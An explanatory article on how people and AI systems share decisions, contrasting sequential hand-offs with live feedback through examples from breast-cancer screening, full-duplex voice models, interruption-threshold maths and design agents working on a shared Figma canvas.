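# Real-time interaction and sequential hand-off in human–AI decision workflows

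## What a hand-off and a live feedback loop are

In a human–AI decision workflow, a person and an AI system both contribute to one decision, such as whether a scan shows cancer or whether a news claim is false. In a sequential hand-off, they work in separate stages, and each receives the other's finished output. In live feedback, they respond to each other while the work is under way. A doctor can work either way with the same AI, and the choice affects what she looks at and how easily anyone can tell afterwards whether the AI helped.

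Vara MG, an AI system used in breast-cancer screening in Germany, combines two kinds of hand-off. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied 461,818 women at 12 sites, where radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the system. In the first hand-off, the software tagged examinations it rated as highly unsuspicious as "normal" before radiologists read them, and the tag appeared in their worklist. This applied to 59.4% of examinations in the AI group. In the second, if a radiologist read a scan as unsuspicious but the software rated it as highly suspicious, the software showed an alert marking the suspect region, which the radiologist could accept or reject. The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077.

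A radiologist can also read with the AI's marks on the image from the start. In the pilot study *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), a device tracked radiologists' gaze as they read chest X-rays with AI-drawn boxes on the screen. With the boxes, they took longer to read and their eyes followed a different path over the lungs. An earlier mammography study, discussed in the same paper, found that readers with AI support looked longer at lesions, looked at less of the remaining breast and diagnosed more accurately. Gaze changed differently in the X-ray study, so the effect of marks on visual search probably depends on the task.

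Boxes on a still image are only partly live, though, because the AI finishes its analysis before the radiologist begins, and nothing she does changes it. Colonoscopy software is more fully live. As the doctor moves a camera through the bowel, the software analyses each new frame and marks possible polyps (growths that can turn cancerous), and the doctor's next movement determines which frames it analyses next.

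### A scale with four dimensions

Hand-off and live feedback are best treated as the ends of a scale. A workflow's position on that scale depends on who starts, how often information passes between the human and the AI, whether both can act at once, and whether either can change the other's unfinished work.

| | "Normal" tag before the reading | Alert after the reading | Boxes during the reading | Marks on live colonoscopy video |
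|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | AI | Radiologist | AI | Doctor, by moving the camera |
| How often information passes | Once | Once, if the two disagree | Once, but it stays in view | Continuously |
| Both act at once | No | No | No, the AI has finished | Yes |
| Either can change the other's unfinished work | No | No, the radiologist reopens a finished reading | The AI affects the reading, but not the reverse | Yes, in both directions |

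Researchers have paid the most attention to who starts the interaction. van Berkel, Skov and Kjeldskov (2021), in *Human-AI Interaction*, divide systems into intermittent ones, where the user asks and the system answers; continuous ones, where the system receives an unbroken stream of input and can respond at any point; and proactive ones, which act on a sensor reading without being asked. They liken the three to dialogue, commentary and prescription. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats initiative as separate from autonomy and combines them into four patterns: instruction, delegation, assistance and co-creation. Initiative alone doesn't determine where a workflow sits on the scale. The mammography alert, for example, appears without a request but is part of a hand-off, because the radiologist has already finished.

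An exchange can also be frequent without being simultaneous, as it is with most chat assistants. These are turn-based, meaning that they take in nothing new while they produce a reply and wait while the user produces theirs. A user who sends a correction every thirty seconds gets something close to live feedback, but only between replies. A few newer systems, such as Thinking Machines' interaction models, take in and produce material at the same time.

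Most research has studied interactions near the hand-off end. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 105 experiments published between 2013 and mid-2023 and found 131 distinct sequences of interaction. In 67 the AI's answer appeared together with the problem, and in 28 it appeared after the person had answered. Only nine let the user adjust the AI's output, and only six involved a dialogue that the AI guided. These experiments largely predate the spread of chatbots, but *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 works from 2023 to 2025 and still found mostly static interfaces and passive systems.

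### Three things called feedback

The word "feedback" covers three flows of information, and confusing them makes studies look more alike than they are. The first is the AI's running comment to the person, like the underlining that appears beneath a misspelled word as someone types. The second is the person's steering of the AI, which counts as live only if it changes the work in progress. Van Berkel and colleagues give the example of a pathologist who searches for old tissue samples similar to a patient's and adjusts the search criteria step by step. The third is users' corrections that developers keep for improving the model later, as in some of the experiments that Gomez and colleagues reviewed. These corrections didn't affect the decision at hand.

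Outcome feedback means telling a person afterwards whether a decision was right, as when a radiologist learns the result of a biopsy. It comes too late for that decision, but it's how a person learns when to follow the AI. Most experiments leave it out; Gomez and colleagues note that they usually end once participants have decided, before anyone sees the consequences. A system can therefore comment every second without giving its user any way to learn whether the comments are good.

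"Human in the loop" is a similarly loose phrase. It means that a person takes part in or approves each decision before it takes effect, which is true of all four columns in the table, so saying that a clinician "remains in the loop" doesn't identify which column applies. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (Woolley, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies the label both when the AI gives its output first and when the person judges first and then considers the AI's output. It uses "human on the loop" for a person who oversees what the AI does, and "human out of the loop" for AI that acts with no oversight. Two human reviewers and six language models then sorted 15 clinical trials by this scheme. They agreed least about trials where the human was on the loop or judged first, and the researchers concluded that trial records make the order of events hard to determine.

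Selective automation lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people. In the German screening programme, radiologists still read the scans tagged "normal", so the programme did not use selective automation. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those scans, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% above that of the group without AI.

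### Reliance, and why agreement does not measure it

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts how most experiments on AI advice borrow a format from older research on human advice, in which a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Often the judge records a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Reliance is the degree to which the person's decision follows the AI's output. A radiologist who changes her reading whenever the software disagrees relies on it completely.

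Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong and the person could have done better unaided. For example, the radiologist correctly sees a harmless cyst, but the AI marks a tumour and she writes "tumour". Under-reliance means rejecting the AI when it is right and the person is wrong, as when she dismisses a correct alert because she has already made up her mind.

Automation bias and anchoring can both lead to over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, as when a radiologist sees the tag "normal" and barely looks at the image. Anchoring is the tendency for a person's final answer to be pulled toward the first answer they see. It can affect even someone who looks carefully. For example, a radiologist who first sees an AI estimate of "70% likely malignant" might study the whole image and settle on 65%, when she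 would have settled on 40% alone. Experiments in diagnosis have measured this effect by changing which answer comes first.

The goal is synergy, where a human and an AI do better together than either does alone. If a radiologist reads 80 of 100 scans correctly and the AI reads 85, a joint score of 90 is synergy. With a joint score of 83, the AI has helped the radiologist, but it would have scored higher without her. Many experiments have had this second result, with the pair doing worse than the AI alone.

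It's tempting to measure over-reliance by counting how often people agree with the AI, but agreement has two sources. Suppose two radiologists each end up agreeing with the AI on 90 scans out of 100. Dr A's provisional answers already matched the AI's on 88 of them, and she switched on 2 of the remaining 12. Dr B's matched on 50, and he switched on 40 of the remaining 50. Their agreement rates are identical, although the AI barely influenced Dr A and decided most of the contested cases for Dr B. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define the level of reliance only over disagreements:

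$$\gamma = \Pr[\,a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\,]$$

Here $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ is the AI's recommendation, and $y^{H}$ is the person's own answer before seeing it. Dr A's level is 2/12, or about 17%, and Dr B's is 40/50, or 80%. The level is undefined when the person and the AI agree from the start.

Even 80% is not over-reliance by itself, because Dr B may have been right to switch. Researchers disagree about how to judge this. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that about half counted any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even where the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. About as many looked only at cases where the person and the AI had disagreed. Guo and colleagues object to case-by-case counting. For them, a person over-relies if they rely on the AI more than an ideally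 rational decision-maker would with the same information and without yet knowing the truth. They also distinguish following the AI too often from following it in the wrong cases, since a person can do the second even if their overall rate is right.

The German screening figures show why the choice of definition matters. After radiologists accepted an alert, 541 women were called back for further tests, and 204 of them proved to have cancer. Judged case by case, the other 337 recalls look like over-reliance, because the radiologist had read the scan as unsuspicious and then accepted a false alarm. But about 38% of the recalls after an accepted alert found a cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group, so accepting an alert was a good decision given the odds, even though it often led to recalling a woman without cancer.

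These calculations need the person's provisional answer, which a hand-off easily supplies. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments had people answer before seeing the AI's advice. In live feedback, the person may never have a complete answer that the AI hasn't influenced. Without one, over-reliance is harder to detect, whether or not it is more common.

### The driver who must take back the wheel

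Concern about hand-offs predates today's AI and comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In supervisory control, a person sets a goal for an automatic system, watches it work and steps in when it fails. People who only monitor lose track of the situation, so they are least prepared when they have to intervene. Deskilling, a decline in unaided performance after a period of working with AI, is a slower problem.

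Conditionally automated cars are the standard example of a hand-off. The car drives itself until it meets something it can't handle, then signals the driver, who may be watching a video, to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) defines take-over time as the interval between that signal and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. In one large set of results it reports, mean take-over times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. The average is a poor guide for design because the distribution has a long tail of slow drivers. Results improve when the warning gives drivers more time than they need, but worsen when that time becomes unnecessarily long.

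Some cars have given far less warning. In the road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two vehicles issued takeover requests an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left their lane, which is shorter than the fastest study mean.

How far the lesson applies to other decisions depends on whether the situation keeps changing before the person takes over. A mammogram is the same image an hour later, so the radiologist who receives it can start from the beginning. In a moving car or on an emergency call, the person needs to have followed events before the hand-off, which is an argument for keeping them involved throughout.

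### The case for each arrangement

The main argument for live exchange is that people often can't say in advance what they want or know. Thinking Machines, an AI company, makes this argument in *Interaction Models*, its 2026 announcement of a system for continuous exchange. It says that users can't fully specify a task and walk away, and that turn-taking limits how much of their knowledge and judgement they can contribute. The company has an obvious interest in this argument, but the argument is reasonable. A doctor may know that a shadow on the lung is a scar from an old operation, and may think to mention it only when she sees the AI circle it. If she can speak up then, she can correct the misunderstanding in a few seconds, rather than receive a finished report built around the shadow and have to work out which conclusions depended on it.

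Live feedback can interrupt people's work. Van Berkel and colleagues point to Clippy, the animated assistant in Microsoft Office that irritated users by interrupting them, and warn that even a useful explanation can distract someone from a continuous task.

Separate stages have the advantage of keeping the two judgements independent. Suppose two readers each miss 20 cancers in 100. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss the same cancer in only 4 cases. If one reader simply adopts the other's answer, they both miss the same 20, and the second reading adds nothing. For this reason, two radiologists in German screening read each mammogram independently, and choosing the AI-supported viewer did not reveal the AI's results to a colleague who hadn't chosen it. If either radiologist finds the scan suspicious, they meet to discuss it, so live exchange begins only after both have committed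 to a judgement.

Separating the stages protects the independence of a second opinion, but only partly. A faint tumour is hard for any reader to see, so two readers' misses are never wholly unrelated. A person and an AI who study the same image also share most of their evidence, even if neither sees the other's answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models what happens when people neglect this overlap and treat the AI's advice as fresh evidence. In the model, when the overlap is high, giving the person AI advice is never the best option, and it is better to let one of them decide alone. A second opinion is therefore most useful when it draws on information the first one lacked.

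## Thinking Machines' interaction models, built for continuous exchange

Live feedback needs an AI that keeps taking in information while it produces output, and most AI systems can't do that. On 11 May 2026 Thinking Machines, a company that Mira Murati and other former OpenAI researchers founded in 2025, announced TML-Interaction-Small, which it calls an interaction model. The model processes sound, video and text continuously, and it can talk while the user is talking. The announcement was a research preview that described the design and test results before the public could use the model.

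### The argument against taking turns

Thinking Machines compares working with a turn-based model, which takes in no new information while it replies, to settling an important disagreement by email. The company argues that people drop out of the work as a result. AI labs often treat working alone as a model's most important ability, so they build interfaces for handing over a task and collecting the result. Users may still have something to contribute, but the interface gives them no way to do so. One developer reported that the benefits of its coding model were less clear in hands-on use.

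In support, the company cites three conditions for good communication from "Grounding in Communication", a 1991 chapter by Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan. Copresence means that people can interact with the same things. Contemporality means that each receives information as the other produces it. Simultaneity means that both can send and receive at once. Two doctors looking at one scan have all three, because either can point at the shadow, each hears the other's remarks as they are spoken, and one can say "no, lower" while the other is still talking. A chat assistant that receives the scan and a typed question has at most copresence.

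But Clark and Brennan's own list also includes two entries that favour writing. Reviewability lets people go back over a message, and revisability lets them correct it before sending it. A written report has both properties, which live speech lacks. Their framework therefore supports live exchange for some kinds of work and slower exchange for others, which is a weaker conclusion than Thinking Machines draws.

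### What a turn detector does

Many voice assistants are turn-based, though they seem livelier than chat. A voice-activity detector, a small program separate from the language model, estimates when the user has stopped speaking. The language model then receives the utterance and generates a complete reply. As the engineer Goedecke explains, such a system is either listening or speaking at any moment.

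The detector adds a delay because it must wait through some silence before signalling that the user has finished. *TASTE2* (2026) describes a spoken-language model that waits for such a detector and took more than a second to make a smooth change of turn. The detector is also much less capable than the model behind it. It can detect that a user has gone quiet, but not that she is adding up a column of figures and doesn't want an answer yet.

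A full-duplex system sends and receives at once, like a telephone rather than a walkie-talkie. The idea predates Thinking Machines' models. Moshi and PersonaPlex, two smaller speech models, also work without a turn detector, though Thinking Machines describes them as built more for speed than for intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime isn't full-duplex. *Instruct-FD* (2026), a benchmark for full-duplex systems, excluded it because its programming interface requires an explicit signal that the user is interrupting.

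### Slices of 200 milliseconds

The interaction model divides time into 200-millisecond slices, which the company calls micro-turns. In each slice, it processes 200 milliseconds of input and generates 200 milliseconds of output. Both are tokens, the small units that a language model reads and writes, and they alternate in a single sequence. The model therefore doesn't listen and speak at the same instant. Goedecke points out that any language model is either reading or writing tokens, and a full-duplex one switches between the two in very small steps.

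While the user talks, the model usually generates silence in each time slice, and it joins in by generating speech instead, so it needs no turn detector. Pauses, overlaps and interruptions stay in the sequence, so the model can use them to track whether a speaker is thinking, correcting herself or inviting a reply.

Shorter slices allow faster reactions but lead to more interruptions. *D2* (2026) varied the slice length in another full-duplex model. With slices of 80 milliseconds, the model started its reply after 0.52 seconds on average, compared with 1.38 seconds for slices of 1,040 milliseconds. But when a speaker paused in the middle of an utterance, the version with the shortest slices stayed quiet in 21% of cases, compared with 62% for the version with the longest. Reply quality was also slightly lower with the shortest slices, at 4.56 out of 5 against 4.84. The slower version might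 well work better for a doctor who thinks aloud.

Thinking Machines' interaction model must produce output every 200 milliseconds, which leaves no time for long reasoning, so the company pairs it with a background model that reasons, searches the web and uses other tools. When a question needs more thought, the interaction model sends the background model the full conversation rather than an isolated query. It keeps talking with the user while results come back piece by piece, and brings them into the conversation when they suit what the user is doing.

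The interaction models need unusual server software because existing programs for serving language models often add a fixed overhead to each request, which adds up when the user's device sends five requests a second. Thinking Machines' server keeps the whole session in the graphics processor's memory and appends each new slice to it.

### One interjection, step by step

Among the requests that the company says a turn detector rules out is "tell me when I've written a bug in my code". Suppose a programmer says this while a camera or shared screen shows her work. In outline, the system would handle it like this:

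1. Her words enter as sound, slice by slice. The model says "okay" and goes back to generating silence, and the request stays in its context.
2. She types for three minutes without speaking. New images keep arriving, and the model generates silence about 900 times.
3. She writes a loop that runs one step past the end of a list. If the interaction model recognises the mistake, it starts speaking in the next slice, while she is still typing.
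4. She talks over it to explain that the extra step is deliberate. Her words enter while the model is speaking, so it can stop in mid-sentence.
5. She then writes a function that might conflict with another file. The interaction model sends the conversation to the background model and stays available to her.
6. The result arrives twenty seconds later, when she is explaining something else. The interaction model waits for a pause before mentioning it.

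A voice assistant with a turn detector fails at the second step. It agrees to help but then stays silent, because only speech can trigger a reply and the user isn't speaking.

The example is demanding for this design. The model splits images into patches of 40 by 40 pixels and processes them only lightly, which saves time, whereas many models first pass images through a large, separately trained encoder. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model* notes that this could limit the model's grasp of fine visual detail such as text, which includes code on a screen. The company's own visual tests used easier tasks, which were counting repetitions of an exercise, answering questions about a video as the answers appear, and saying when an action starts and stops.

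The live system also contains a small hand-off in the fifth step. If the programmer corrects a misunderstanding during those twenty seconds, the correction helps only if it reaches the background model before that model finishes the work. Eight days after the preview, Thinking Machines Lab offered $100,000 grants in *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) and listed live steering of AI agents during long tasks among the problems it wanted researchers to work on.

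### Test results and their limits

TML-Interaction-Small has 276 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and uses 12 billion of them for any one token. Thinking Machines compared it with the real-time models available in May:

| | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning | GPT-realtime-2.0, highest reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
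| Delay before taking its turn (seconds) | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.63 | 0.57 |
| Handling of overlapping speech (FD-bench v1.5) | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 54.3 |
| Following instructions in spoken conversation (Audio MultiChallenge, %) | 43.4 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 26.8 |
| Questions about live video (QIVD, %) | 54.0 | 57.5 | 58.2 | 54.7 |

Thinking Machines' model replied almost three times as fast as GPT-realtime-2.0 but only 0.17 seconds faster than Gemini. Its lead was much larger in handling overlapping speech, but it had no lead on live video.

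The background model raised accuracy on BigBench Audio, a test of reasoning about spoken questions, from 75.7% for the interaction model alone to 96.5%. The quickest interjections therefore come from the weaker model, which is awkward for decision-making because a user in the middle of a task has little time to check them.

FD-bench v1.5, which other researchers call Full-Duplex-Bench, uses recordings of people speaking. *DiffuPlex* (2026) lists 498 examples: 200 interruptions, 98 short acknowledgements such as "uh-huh", 100 remarks to a third person and 100 cases of background speech. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), the benchmark classifies whether the model responds to the overlap or resumes what it was saying, and times how quickly it stops and starts again. The company's own two audio tests also have fixed answers. In one, the model must supply a word every time the speaker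 slips into another language, and it gets credit only if both the word and the timing are right.

These tests measure timing and the quality of replies. They can't show whether users make better decisions, since a recorded speaker never changes her mind or follows bad advice. To test that, researchers would have to give some people the live model and others a turn-based version of the same model, on tasks with known answers. Some of the model's interjections would need to be wrong so that the experiment could detect over-reliance.

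Thinking Machines says that sound and video fill the model's context quickly, so very long sessions remain difficult, and that a poor internet connection makes the exchange much worse. The company expects interaction to improve in larger models, but its larger ones were too slow to run in real time.

### Does the ability have to be inside the model?

The company also makes the stronger claim that interactivity must be part of the model itself. It cites "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which Richard Sutton argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually outperform hand-designed components. On this view, a larger model will be both more intelligent and a better collaborator, but a separate turn detector will limit it.

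Later results count partly against this. *HiThink Turn* (2026) put a separate turn-taking module in front of a conventional chain of components. The resulting system had the best combined interaction score of those compared, with an average delay of 0.625 seconds. *DuplexOmni* (2026) tested a system with a fast layer for interaction and a separate one for thinking. Good turn-taking evidently doesn't require much intelligence, since replacing the thinking layer with a weaker model lowered the turn-taking score only from 72.6% to 72.1%, while the audio reasoning score fell from 77.2% to 50.3%.

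But turn-taking is probably the easier part. A small module can tell when a sentence is over, but it would need to understand the subject to tell whether the sentence is false. The company's argument is more convincing for requests like the programmer's than for ordinary conversation.

### Releases since May 2026

In May, Semafor's *Thinking Machines previews ‘interaction models’* said that the top labs could follow with something similar. OpenAI did so in July with GPT-Live, a full-duplex model. It replaced a turn-based voice system that had 150 million weekly users, according to Gizchina's *ChatGPT’s ‘smartest voice model ever’ is rolling out to everyone* (2026). OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced developer access in September. Like the Thinking Machines system, GPT-Live-1 can delegate harder reasoning to other models while it keeps talking.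 IlSoftware.it's *OpenAI lancia le API per le conversazioni vocali con GPT-Live-1* (2026) reports that it scored 30% better on Full-Duplex-Bench than GPT-Realtime-2.1. The model still supports turn detection for applications that need clear boundaries between speakers.

Google's newest model is also fast. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* reports an initial delay of 0.39 seconds, down from more than a second in the previous generation. The model offers developers "proactive video" and does multi-step work while the conversation continues. The table therefore uses rival models that both companies have since replaced.

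Thinking Machines had planned a limited preview followed by a wider release in 2026, but it has since released other models instead. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) presents a general-purpose model with the same parameter counts as the interaction model. Inkling 2 Small, which followed in November, is strongest at long autonomous work, and The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* notes that it doesn't support audio. The company's online model list includes Inkling 2 Small but still links to the May announcement for the interaction model, so the wider release had apparently not happened by the time Inkling 2 Small came out.

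Two outside studies tested competitors of TML-Interaction-Small but not the model itself. *Instruct-FD* tested whether six full-duplex systems follow instructions about when to speak, and *DuplexLedger* (2026) tested the memory of five publicly available full-duplex systems during long sessions.

### When an interruption is worth making

A system that can speak at any moment needs a way to decide when to speak. The standard treatment of this problem, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), is much older than these models. It applied decision theory to LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar with the details filled in. Professor Mutlu still teaches the paper as the foundational framework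 for systems that act unprompted.

Horvitz's rule compares four outcomes. The system acts ($A$) or doesn't ($\neg A$), and the user either has the goal in question ($G$) or doesn't ($\neg G$). Each combination has a utility $u$, a number for how good it is for the user. If $p$ is the probability that she has the goal, given the evidence, the expected utilities are:

$$EU(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

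$$EU(\neg A) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

The system should act when the first is larger. To find the point where they are equal, let $B = u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)$, the benefit of acting when she wants help, and $C = u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)$, the cost of acting when she doesn't. Setting the two expressions equal gives $pB = (1-p)C$, so the threshold is:

$$p^* = \frac{C}{B + C}$$

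Suppose a useful interruption gains the programmer 10 points, a needless one loses her 2, and silence is worth 0. The system should speak whenever the probability that an interruption is useful exceeds a threshold of 2/(10 + 2), or 1/6. If needless interruptions lose her 5 points, the threshold rises to 5/(10 + 5), or 1/3. A warning with a 25% chance of being useful is worth giving in the first case, where its expected value is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, but not in the second, where it is 2.5 − 3.75 = −1.25.

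For interruptions right at the threshold of 1/6, five out of six would be needless and the user would still break even. But the rule treats each interruption separately, and a user who has dismissed five in a row may lose patience and ignore the sixth.

The threshold also depends on the situation. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating deeply on something else, so the system needs to be surer before it acts. The threshold falls when she is in a hurry, because missing a chance to help then does more harm. LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves.

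The system can also ask before acting, which usually helps less than acting when the user wants help but does less harm when she doesn't. Suppose asking "shall I check that loop?" is worth 7 points to the programmer if she wants help and -1 if she doesn't, while a full interruption is still worth 10 or -2. The system should then stay silent when the probability that she wants help is below 1/8, ask when it is between 1/8 and 1/4, and interrupt when it is above 1/4. In a spoken conversation the range for asking may be narrower, because a question interrupts her too.

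The system can also wait. Horvitz timed how long people spent on an email before turning to their calendar and found that the delay grew nonlinearly with the length of the message. LookOut used this pattern to hold back its offers until the user was likely to be ready. But help loses value as it gets later, and how long it can be delayed depends on the task. A warning about a bug can come after the programmer finishes the line, while a warning about a wrong turn on the motorway has to come before the exit.

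LookOut decided whether to act when a user opened a message. An interaction model can speak in every slice, or 18,000 times an hour. If it wrongly spoke in one slice in 10,000, the user would get nearly two needless interruptions an hour. Thinking Machines doesn't describe an explicit expected-utility calculation; the model's choices come from its training. But as Horvitz observes, any threshold for action implies some weighing of benefits against drawbacks, even if nobody has written it down.

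### Whether growing reliance is a cost

In LookOut, whether an interruption was right depends on what the user wanted, so opening the calendar was helpful if she wanted it. Warnings about bugs and diagnoses are different, because a user can welcome one that turns out to be false. An interruption that persuades her to change correct code does much more harm than one she ignores, which only distracts her for a moment.

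The rule can include this if $p$ stands for the probability that the warning is correct. Suppose a false warning loses 2 points as an interruption and another 20 if the programmer acts on it. If she acts on 30% of false warnings, the expected loss is 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 8, and the threshold is 8/18, or 44%. If she relies on the system more and acts on 60% of them, the expected loss is 14 and the threshold is 14/24, or 58%. The threshold should therefore be higher for a programmer who follows the system more readily. The loss from acting on a false warning belongs in the rule because it is a direct consequence of giving the warning.

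Deskilling is harder to account for. Each time the system catches a bug, the programmer loses a chance to find it herself. If that lost practice is worth 4 points, a useful interruption gains her only 6, and the original threshold of 1/6 rises to 2/(6 + 2), or 1/4. Counting the loss makes sense because thousands of small losses can add up to a large one that isn't visible in any single interruption. But nobody can confidently put a value on one missed chance to practise, and some users don't need the skill. It is also somewhat objectionable for a system to withhold a warning about a real bug for the programmer's own good when she has asked to hear about bugs. It seems better to let her choose, for example by switching the warnings off for part of the week.

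A system that learns from its users' behaviour could make the problem worse. LookOut kept learning from what its users did. If a user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, it stored the message as an example of when she wanted help. That works for scheduling, but a diagnostic assistant trained the same way would count every accepted warning as a success, including the false ones. As doctors came to accept more of its warnings, it would estimate a higher probability that the next one was worth giving and interrupt more often. Training the assistant on biopsy results instead of on whether the doctor agreed could break this loop.

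## AI agents that share a workspace with people

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, such as building a web page or finding a flight, and chooses each step itself. People mostly use agents by sequential hand-off, giving an instruction and looking at the result later. If a person and an agent can work in the same program, both can change the same object at the same time. Thinking Machines' interaction models have to judge when to speak, while an agent in a shared workspace also has to judge what a person's edit means and whether it should change the agent's next steps.

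### An agent that undid people's edits

In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an agent for Figma, a design program in which several people can edit one canvas. The designer could watch the agent work on the canvas. She gave it spoken instructions and could select objects to show what she meant. The agent then worked in rounds, up to a maximum of ten. In each round it chose from 38 operations, such as drawing a rectangle, carried out the ones it chose, and compared the canvas before and after to check whether it had completed its plan.

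Ten professional designers used the agent to make one section of a web page and then a whole page. All ten could anticipate its next steps. Five noticed during the work that it had misunderstood the task, and four realised that their own instructions had been unclear. One could tell how the opening section was developing and started collecting reference images for the next one. Watching the agent took little effort because the designers could see a button appear without reading a paragraph about it.

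Seeing the work made most of the designers want to join in, but the agent couldn't tell its own changes from theirs. If a designer moved a heading in the middle of a round, the agent might detect only that the heading was in the wrong place. It sometimes misread or reverted designers' edits, and those who experienced this stopped intervening. Six also said that other agents had made them wary of interrupting. They saved their ideas about working together for the interview afterwards.

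### How CLEO interprets an edit

The second system, CLEO, has three modules for keeping track of who did what. One records what the designer did while the agent was idle, so that the agent doesn't start from an outdated picture of the canvas. Another runs while the agent works and summarises the agent's changes and the designer's separately. The third revises the agent's plan only if the designer's changes conflict with it or point in a new direction. Otherwise the agent treats the designer's changes as separate work and continues.

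Suppose an agent is building three price cards and then a footer. While it fills in the second card, a designer rounds the corners of the first. If she is showing how the cards should look, the agent should round the other two as well. If she draws the footer herself, the agent should skip that step. If she copies a card to an empty part of the canvas and experiments with it, the agent should leave the copy alone. Because these are all edits to cards and footers, the agent can tell them apart only by their context.

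The designer can also call CLEO by name and add an instruction, which takes effect in the next round, or press a button to stop it. Both can therefore work at the same time and change each other's unfinished work. But CLEO receives information only once per round, so the interaction is much less continuous than with a system that processes input in 200-millisecond slices.

### When designers stepped in

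Twelve designers used CLEO for two tasks. They had 30 minutes to fill in a missing section of a portfolio site and 40 minutes to design a start-up's page from scratch. The next day they watched clips of their sessions and explained their actions. Son and colleagues divided the sessions into 255 turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one request.

The designers worked concurrently with the agent in 33.73% of turns. They gave it spoken directions in 26.67% and stopped it in 7.06%. They watched it at some point in 70.20% and left it alone at some point in 69.41%. In about 44% of turns they did only one of the last two, so they often simply handed the work off, even though the system was built for joint work.

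The figure for concurrent work also covers more than live feedback. It includes editing an element together with the agent, finishing one of its pending steps and demonstrating a change for it to follow. It also includes copying part of the agent's output for use elsewhere and duplicating the whole unfinished piece to develop separately. Copying lets a designer start sooner but doesn't necessarily affect what the agent does.

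Six triggers led designers from watching to acting:

| Trigger | Share of turns | What the designer did |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's unfinished work gave her an idea | 4.31% | Worked concurrently |
| She wanted to see or use a result sooner | 14.51% | Worked concurrently |
| The work had reached a stage that needed fine detail | 9.80% | Worked concurrently |
| The agent had taken the task in an unintended direction | 10.59% | Worked concurrently, redirected it or stopped it |
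| The quality had dropped too low | 15.29% | Worked concurrently, redirected it or stopped it |
| She thought of a new task for the agent | 15.29% | Redirected it or stopped it |

Two of these triggers, an unintended direction and a drop in quality, should become rarer as agents improve. Son and colleagues argue that concurrent work will remain useful anyway, because people also discover what they want by watching. That seems right, but the agent's work sparked new ideas in only 11 of the 255 turns. People wanted an earlier result more than three times as often, and a faster agent would make that less common.

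What a designer did after a trigger depended on four enabling factors: whether she knew what the agent could do, how important her own work was compared with the agent's, whether she found it easier to explain a change or to make it, and how she expected the agent to respond. In the decision model the researchers built from these factors, a designer who doesn't yet know what the agent can do watches it, often to the end and even when something goes wrong. One who does know first compares the importance of the two tasks. If her own matters much more, she leaves the agent alone, but she repeats the comparison as her work progresses and may return to watching.

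Once the user is watching, she responds to a trigger in one of several ways. She edits the canvas if she has no other work and thinks direct changes will work. She speaks if she is busy and expects the agent to understand. She stops the agent if she doesn't know how to help or thinks the agent can't do the task, and she may do nothing if correcting the agent would be too much trouble. After editing or speaking, she goes back to weighing the two tasks. Giving the agent a new task restarts the process.

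The model fits the turns the researchers used to build it, but they haven't yet tested it on new ones. The study also didn't compare CLEO with a hand-off version or grade the finished pages. It explains why people join in, but doesn't show whether this produces better designs.

### What the workspace has to provide

The two studies suggest four requirements for a shared workspace. The first is that people can see intermediate work in a form they can take in quickly. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company. Ten often watched an agent to catch mistakes, and one stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. But participants mostly found the agents' written reasoning illegible. A half-built page is easier to follow than a long commentary on building it. The right amount of detail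 also varies, since some of CLEO's users wanted to see every operation when the stakes were high, while others preferred to see only completed stages.

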